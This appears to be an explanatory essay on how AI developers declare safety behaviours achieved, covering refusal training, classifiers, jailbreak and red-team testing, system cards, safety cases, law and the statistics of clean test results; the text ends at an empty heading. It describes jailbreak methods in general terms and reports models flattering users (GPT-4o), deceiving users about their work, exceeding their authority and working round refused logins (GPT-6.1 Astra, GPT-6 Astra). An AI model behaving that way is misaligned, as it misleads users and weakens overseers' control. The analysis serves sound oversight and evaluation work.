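# When AI developers declare a safety behaviour achieved, and what adversarial users then find

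## What it means to say a safety behaviour has been achieved

A safety behaviour is something an AI system does, or declines to do, because its developer wants to prevent harm. The most familiar one is refusal, as when a chatbot that helps a student with chemistry homework declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. Chatbot developers, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), regularly announce that such a behaviour is in place. They write that a new model refuses a certain class of request, that a fault users complained of is gone, or that the protections are good enough for public release.

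Customers, regulators and parents rely on these announcements, mostly without any means of checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, found that they have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. It also found that companies differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model giving harmful help. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, according to the report, but still at a relatively high rate.

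### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. After this first stage of training, the model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. The Indian Express describes raw systems that people can coax into explaining how to buy illegal firearms online. The developer therefore trains the model further, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. To teach refusal, the developer shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer, and the model learns to refuse similar ones.

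It is hard to know how far that resemblance extends, because nobody records its limits. Bengio and colleagues write that even flawless feedback can leave a model that behaves differently in unfamiliar settings, and they cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons for such gaps. Safety training covers less ground than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model may be able to carry out a request that safety training didn't cover. The model has also learned to follow instructions, which can conflict with refusing. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they build attacks and train the model to withstand them, but this requires specific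 examples of failure, so they are usually behind attackers.

In ordinary software, an engineer can read the code that refuses a request. A cash machine's program, for example, contains a line that compares the sum requested with the balance and declines if the sum is larger, and the customer's choice of words has no effect on it. Such programs also have faults, sometimes serious ones. But a language model has no separate line for refusals that an engineer could inspect or correct, because its refusals come from the same learned numbers that produce everything else it writes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, says that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but that these are generally easier to find and patch than ways round a language model's safeguards.

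Because training leaves gaps, developers add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests, answers or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It misses some harmful exchanges and blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. These are the developer's own measurements, but they illustrate both kinds of error.

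The developer also chooses which requests a classifier blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. After the launch, it moved the biology classifier's boundary so that it would block far fewer benign requests. A claim that a classifier blocks something therefore applies only to a particular setting, which the developer can change without renaming the product.

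Monitoring works more slowly. Companies keep records of use, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. They have to do this across an enormous volume of traffic, and they are wary of shutting out legitimate customers. Some misuse is very hard to detect, such as when a person splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. Some developers also let only approved customers use the most capable or least restricted version.

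Developers call the combination defence in depth, and the argument for it is partly arithmetic. Suppose refusal training misses one attack in 20 and a classifier also misses one in 20. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in 400 gets past both. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express said, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true only to the extent that the layers fail independently, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may share failures with the models they monitor. An input strange enough to confuse one language model may well confuse another, and then the true figure lies somewhere between one in 400 and one in 20. Defence in depth is still better than a single layer, but developers have to test the whole system to measure how much better, because multiplying the error rates of the parts can give a figure that is far too low.

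### Four statements in one announcement

A hypothetical developer writes 500 requests for a forbidden recipe and submits each one to its new model once. The model refuses all 500, and the developer announces that the model "does not provide the recipe". Readers could interpret that statement in at least four ways.

"It did not happen in our test" means that the recipe never appeared when that version of the model was given those 500 wordings, in the judgement of whoever graded the answers. If the company ran the test honestly, this stays true even if someone extracts the recipe the next day. Statisticians can extend the result only to other requests of the same kind, within a margin that depends on the size of the test.

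To claim that a behaviour "happens less than before", a developer needs the previous model's result for comparison. If the previous model gave the recipe in response to 60 of the same 500 requests and the new model never does, that is good evidence that something has changed. The claim would also be true if the count fell only to 20, which leaves many failures. The comparison is weaker if the developer trained the new model on the test requests, because the result then reflects memory of those requests as well as any wider tendency to refuse.

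"We judge it safe enough to release" expresses a decision, which later sections call a sign-off. The decision depends partly on the 500 refusals, but also on how much damage the recipe could do, whether a library or a weaker model already supplies it, how many chemists the safeguards would obstruct, and what monitoring would catch after release. People who agree about the test can therefore disagree about the release. A sign-off can be reckless even after a perfect score, and known failures can be acceptable if the recipe is for something minor, such as a stink bomb.

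The claim "it will not happen" is a guarantee that no input in some stated set will produce the recipe. If the set is "anything a user can type", the guarantee covers every language, conversation length and phrasing, including phrasings nobody has thought of yet. Five hundred refusals are far from enough to support that claim, and a single counterexample refutes it.

Careful developers separate the different claims they make about a safeguard. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, makes four within a few lines: no tester had found a broad way round the safeguards; the safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of misuse; the remaining risk was comparable to that of models already on the market; and perfect resistance was probably beyond any company at present. If these are shortened to "The model refuses such requests", the sentence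 gives no date, sample or rate, and a reader who knows nothing of the test will naturally take it as a guarantee.

Testers outside the companies face the same difficulty. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a minimum standard for safeguards. It states that failing the standard shows that a model's safeguards fall short of the best available, but that passing does not guarantee the model is secure. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a run of refusals leaves open whether another attempt would succeed.

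### Adversarial users and ordinary ones

An adversarial user deliberately tries to get a system to do what its safeguards forbid. An input, or series of inputs, that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Some adversarial users are criminals, many are just curious, and others work on red teams employed by developers and governments. Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. A red-teamer may type the same words as a criminal but uses the answer differently.

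A narrow jailbreak yields a single forbidden answer or a few closely related ones, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most, because a person with a harmful project needs many answers and cannot easily invent a new trick for each. Xander Davies, who attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction in *State of Jailbreaks* between a one-off toxic reply and a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output, exceeds 75% in at least one of the fields they tested, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By that rule, a method that works 60% of the time in every field is not universal, though a patient user could do a lot with it.

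So whether "nobody has found a universal jailbreak" is true depends on what the person claiming it counts as universal. The meaning of "jailbreak" itself is also disputed. SecurityWeek reported that after a well-known jailbreaker published screenshots of answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, since a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That definition is defensible, but it also lets a developer acknowledge an unwanted answer and still maintain that its safeguards held.

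Most people who find a gap in a safeguard find it by accident. They may talk to a chatbot every evening for months, write in Swahili, paste in a very long document, or be in despair and say so. Each of them creates pressure, meaning a condition that makes a safeguard more likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by defining robustness as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, which includes resistance to malicious users but is not limited to it. Adversarial and ordinary users also expose different faults. Adversarial users search for the rare input that works, while ordinary users are so numerous that they run into rare failures by chance. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will appear about 100 times a day in a product that handles ten million conversations daily. When a red team passes a model, it has tested the model only against adversarial users.

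### Repetition and choice

One advantage attackers have over the developer is that they lose little when an attempt fails, so they can keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent, a person who makes a thousand of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough.

An attacker can also choose to target a weaker product. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and calculated that they allow more than 100 million valid combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that experts had put together. Random search found a universal jailbreak for the two weaker models, at an average cost of roughly \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

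All of those attacks were chosen in advance, forming what testers call a fixed attack set. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes approach in response to the system's refusals. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of this first version of their standard because they tend to be more complex and expensive. The clean results for the two stronger models are therefore little evidence of how those models would hold up against an attacker who learns from each refusal. Some people who discover a jailbreak also keep it secret so that the developer will not fix it.

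Safeguards can be useful even when they can be broken. Davies reports that his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, although the team has broken every model it has tried. The extra time deters people and gives monitoring a chance to notice them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, said in remarks reprinted by Communications of the ACM that no system is perfect and that what matters is how much effort a jailbreak takes. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. In tests by Anthropic, some cut a model's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it much less, which the company found worrying.

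### How a closed behaviour returns

Even if the hypothetical developer did find a leak, trained the model against it, and now gets 500 refusals out of 500, the model can still reveal the recipe in three ways.

One way to get around a trained refusal is to reword the request. The model has learned to refuse the requests in its training and similar ones, so an attacker only needs a request that is different enough. Timm and colleagues expected the exact text of well-known jailbreaks to work poorly, since developers patch those, so they kept the mechanism of each and rewrote the text.

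A fix can be lost without any attack, because training a new version changes the model's internal numbers and may weaken a refusal that held in the previous one. Improvement in one field also doesn't show that others have improved. Expert-built attacks yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the four other fields they yielded about as many against the newer model, or more. Vassilev and colleagues treat any evaluation as a measurement at one moment, whose result later training, greater capability or new attacks can overturn.

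The remaining route is a condition the test never covered. If all 500 requests were single questions in English, the results don't show how the model behaves on the fortieth turn of a conversation, when a request is inside an image, or when it has access to other software. Topic can matter as much as format. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took his team around five hours for the biological requests that the developer had worked hardest to block, and around ten minutes for other harmful categories. A developer could truthfully publish the biological result while users posted harmful answers on other subjects.

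Each route calls for a different check. Rerunning the same 500 requests on every new version will catch a fix that has stopped working. It will not catch a new wording that gets past the model, so someone has to look for those with adaptive attacks. More requests of the old kind will not reveal a failure under an untested condition. The developer has to think of the condition first or wait for a user to run into it.

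## How developers sign off: the evidence in their own documents

The large AI developers follow broadly similar steps to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. Each company has its own staff and outsiders test the model, then compares the results with its safety framework, a set of rules it has written for itself about which abilities require which protections. Senior people then decide whether to sign off, and the company publishes a report on the safety tests, called a system card, with the model. OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are detailed enough for a reader to follow the whole process.

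### From the first test to the system card

OpenAI tests the model without the classifiers used in the finished product. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in biology, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to the most severe requests, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate research or a weapon, Astra scored 0.970 to Sol's 0.911. It scored slightly lower than Sol on harmless requests, 0.978 to 0.989, because it refused more of them.

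OpenAI staff also attacked Astra, first by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. They found that its resistance had not materially weakened, then tried variations and searched automatically for new methods. One part of this automated work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the attackers could read the model's private reasoning, which users can't see. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). OpenAI added mitigations and continues to test them.

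OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. It can therefore sign off on a model while believing that somebody will eventually break its safeguards.

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra through an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the attack had damaged the model's abilities. The testers may still have got Astra to do forbidden things, but nothing serious enough to meet those criteria.

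SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its own list of requests and found a lower refusal rate. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers the model did not refuse varied widely in risk, so the remaining 17.1% are not all dangerous. Both sets of tests show that Astra is stricter than Sol with harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusal rates differ between the two sets, and much of that difference may come from who wrote the requests and what they counted as a refusal.

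The company then compares the model with a threshold in its safety framework, which is called the Preparedness Framework at OpenAI, the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, and the Frontier Safety Framework at Google DeepMind. A threshold usually describes a dangerous capability, and crossing it obliges the developer to have stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

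Even comparing a score with a threshold can require judgement. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as its threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but its refusal training had led it to refuse many of the questions, which made its underlying ability harder to measure. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score rises to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a jailbreak might recover the withheld answers.

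Thresholds are also less useful once models score close to the maximum on the tests, which testers call saturation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and reviews these documents at length, thinks Anthropic has reached that point. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he complained that the company had acknowledged the confusion and then proceeded "on the basis of vibes". If a model aces every test for a property, he argues, the developer should either presume that it has the property or admit that it needed better tests. About five months later, he reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic had judged that model roughly as capable as one that had stayed below certain thresholds, and had concluded that Opus 5 stayed below them too. He accepts that inference, but objects that the tests of autonomy were still saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix. These are one critic's readings, but they correctly identify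 where the tests stop being informative and somebody has to use judgement.

Deciding whether the safeguards are adequate takes even more judgement. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The word "sufficiently" does not specify a refusal rate. According to the system card, staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which remains private because it contains details that could help attackers. The report informed a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI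 Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders therefore know which bodies took part in the decision but cannot read the report that informed it.

A card can change after release. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI expanded the caveats to explain that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Both changes appear in a public log, which is good practice, but a customer who decided on launch day whether to use the model read a less cautious version.

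Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi compared two cards from late 2025, a brief overview from Google for Gemini 3 Pro and a document of about 150 pages from Anthropic. He wrote that Google's card often mentioned a test without giving its result, and that Anthropic's did the same in several places.

### Two safeguard claims and their numbers

OpenAI writes near the top of Astra's card that "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors." The clearest figures behind this claim are in *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but few readers would guess from the word "robust" that about one request in 12 still got past them.

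The post does not say how many requests the set contained or how they were chosen. The card does describe OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacker programs wrote under instructions to break earlier GPT models. As OpenAI points out, older models were therefore bound to do badly on it. If the 91.5% and the 59% come from prompts of that kind, the gap between them partly reflects which models the prompts were written to break, and the improvement against new attacks could be smaller.

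OpenAI took two precautions against this. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker program that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. The company also ran adaptive attacks over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt up to a given number. Astra did better than earlier models on these attacks too. All these tests leave out the classifiers, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

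OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, repeats that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol and attributes this to offline tests and a rigorous testing programme. It gives no success rate for attacks, so someone who reads only the overview can't tell whether one attack in 12 gets through or one in 12,000.

A published rate can also mislead readers who mistake what it counts. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it will follow them. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, with each query counted separately. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the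 figures don't conflict, but the second is more useful to a company that lets Astra read its email, because an attacker can send 15 emails.

Anthropic's autumn *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. In its summary, the *System Card* states that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, includes "additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The sentence gives no figure and does not specify which tasks the safeguards cover or whether they hold when someone tries to get round them.

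"Prevent" is a stronger word than "robust", since most people would not say that a safeguard that usually works prevents misuse. Read literally, Anthropic's sentence is a guarantee about a set of tasks that it doesn't define. The company has its own doubts about perfect resistance, so it presumably means something weaker, such as that the safeguards are meant to block those tasks and mostly do.

Anthropic has published more useful claims. In August 2025, its *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for the previous model. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, and the margins are narrow enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The description makes clear that the result covers only single requests.

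The summaries of Anthropic's 2026 cards describe safety results in words rather than numbers. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 kept "high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests. In June, it had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The Sonnet 5 summary at least includes a comparison and a drawback, but customers can't tell from either summary how many harmful answers to expect.

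### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best public account of a sign-off that went wrong concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

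The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

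Staff had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. They had also run the kind of safety evaluations that can block a launch. These concentrated on harm by malicious users but also covered sensitive questions about suicide or health. Then, in an A/B test, they gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

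Internal experts had also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and the company was already researching closely related problems.

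OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a vague unease. It launched, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), writing on the day of OpenAI's explanation, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It described the checks as fairly extensive, with something like hundreds of signals, and said that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky when odd behaviour is common and hard to pin down.

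Interconnects has a point. If testers often feel that something is off and are usually wrong, a company that always listened to them would never release anything, and OpenAI has not said how often such warnings turn out to be wrong. But the favourable A/B test result could not count against the testers' suspicion, however many users the test included. An A/B test shows whether people like a model, and people tend to like being flattered, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well.

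OpenAI monitored the update for two days and had decided by Sunday 27 April that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training, more guardrails and broader evaluations. In a longer account on 2 May, the company made a more specific commitment to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good.

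Six days later, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He wrote that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. He considered that only part of the story, and asked what such tests would have shown and whether the restored model was any better.

His second question was fair, because OpenAI had gone back to an older version that it had also released without a dedicated sycophancy test. The company described that version's answers as "more balanced" but gave no measurement. Users had good reason to believe that the April change was gone, but much less reason to believe that ChatGPT no longer flattered people, which is what many would understand by "fixed".

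### A release withheld: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice and decided the other way, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the main points of a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to exceed its authority, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reaching for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

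Both are the kind of behavioural problem that OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI also had better evidence than in April 2025, when it had no sycophancy test to support its testers' impressions. In 2026 it had tests on which the new model did worse than the old one. The evidence improved partly because of experience with other models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when employees began to use it, and the existing pre-release tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access.

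OpenAI's threshold for releasing a model is less clear. On the same sort of test, GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, tried to get round barriers such as a refused login in 19% of runs, against 64% for Sol, according to OpenAI's card. The tests mostly involved low stakes and left out the finished product's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor and GPT-6.1 had slipped back, which may have mattered more to OpenAI's decisions than any absolute rate. A model can meet a standard that only rules out getting worse and still fail often.

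Competition and reputation may also have played a part. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the cancellation on television as normal business because the model would not have been good for users, a reason that could apply to any weak product. Outsiders can't check either explanation by testing GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released it. The episode does show that OpenAI can refuse to sign off on a planned launch, which makes the sign-offs it does give somewhat more informative.

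### Safety cases

A system card reports many results and leaves the reader to draw an overall conclusion. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. The writer begins with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

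Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not give a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. It might argue that the model refuses nearly all such requests, that a classifier stops most of the answers that slip through, and that staff will notice and ban a persistent user before he collects enough answers. Each step needs its own evidence. The argument also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is easy to overlook in a table of results. Once that assumption is stated, a critic can challenge it, and if it fails, the developer knows which conclusion is no longer supported.

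On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying the idea during training, before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the standard of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

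*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes specific procedures in the guidelines. The documentation must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model from other systems, and how it monitors what the model does. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. Once the safety case is complete, a member of another team writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the people responsible for the run must reply. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review everything, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the argument is valid. If a problem later undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every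 affected run.

When GPT-4o launched, testers felt that something was wrong and the launch team had numbers, but nobody was responsible for asking whether those numbers could have detected the fault. The dissenting report required by the new procedure would make that somebody's job. The vetoes are a weaker protection than they may appear, because everyone who holds one works for the company and shares its interest in finishing the run. The guidelines deal mainly with a model that acts badly of its own accord during training, so a developer would need a separate case to show that a released product can withstand adversarial users.

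By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced and saying that its new requirements slowed releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had since proposed extending the principle to the whole industry, so that companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments might have.

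### Where the law applies

Frameworks, cards and safety cases are mostly promises companies make about themselves. Some laws attach consequences to a company's public statements, while others require it to run tests but don't regulate how it words its announcements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, belongs to the first group. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million also may not mislead about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to \$1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for these larger developers.

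The law is limited in two ways. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about safeguards against biological weapons could therefore fall under the law, but a false claim to have stopped a chatbot from flattering users almost certainly would not. The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would not cover an invented refusal rate, but it would make OpenAI's stated belief that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk much harder to attack, because a prosecutor would have to show that no reasonable company could have held that belief on the evidence available.

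Federal law is broader, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, whatever the product. The Commission regards a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules could cover an announcement that a developer has fixed sycophancy or made a chatbot safe for teenagers. They also make the choice of verb important. If a product page tells parents that safeguards "prevent" something, but the developer's own tests show that they fail one time in 12, the company has a legal problem that it could largely have avoided by publishing the failure rate beside the claim. It is less certain how far this reasoning extends to technical system cards, which few consumers read.

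The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far heavier penalty than California's. But Article 55, which contains the testing duty, sets no success rate that a model must reach, so a provider that tests thoroughly, records repeated successful jailbreaks and takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk may have complied. The Act does penalise misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, so a company has to be more careful in those answers than in its launch announcement. Adversarial testing would not necessarily have caught the GPT-4o fault, which appeared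 without any adversary.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. An auditor who can see internal records can discover things that no reader of a system card could, such as that a promised test never took place or that a published score left out the worst results. But an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. If the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own framework, and that framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor can confirm that the right people met and agreed the safeguards were sufficient, but someone has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they hold.

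## What a clean test result can prove

When a safeguard withstands every attack in a test, how much the testers learn depends on how many attacks they tried. The hypothetical developer whose model refused all 500 requests can calculate the highest failure rate still plausible given that result. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests.

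### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests of some kind, and a tester picks n of those requests at random. The chance that the model refuses the first one is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

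(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: zero failures in n independent trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. At any higher rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20.

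AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers often use, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 520 refusals are too few to show that.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades, because a trial with a few hundred patients can easily miss a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that regulators require it for side effects that never appeared during trials. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

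Some AI researchers report clean results in the same way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports zero false positives among 20 components as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. It warns that this is no guarantee for kinds of component outside the test. Bounds are this loose whenever there are few trials, as in a US government test described in a later section.

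### How a faulty model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known fault will pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls such a pass false certification. Her July paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm. The mathematics is elementary, as she says, and readers can check it with a calculator.

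A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, so the test will miss the fault more often than it finds it. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer needs 2,995 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100, and the faulty model would pass it 12% of the time. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests will pass the 520-prompt test 95% of the time.

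These figures assume a single run. A developer who reruns the test with fresh prompts until the result is clean gives the model several chances to pass. The model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 93% chance of passing at least one of three runs. A reader therefore needs to know how many runs the developer made and whether it changed the model between them.

Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one takes even more prompts. If the old model fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a new model's failure rate is low and still be unable to show that it is lower than the old model's.

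### A ladder of claims

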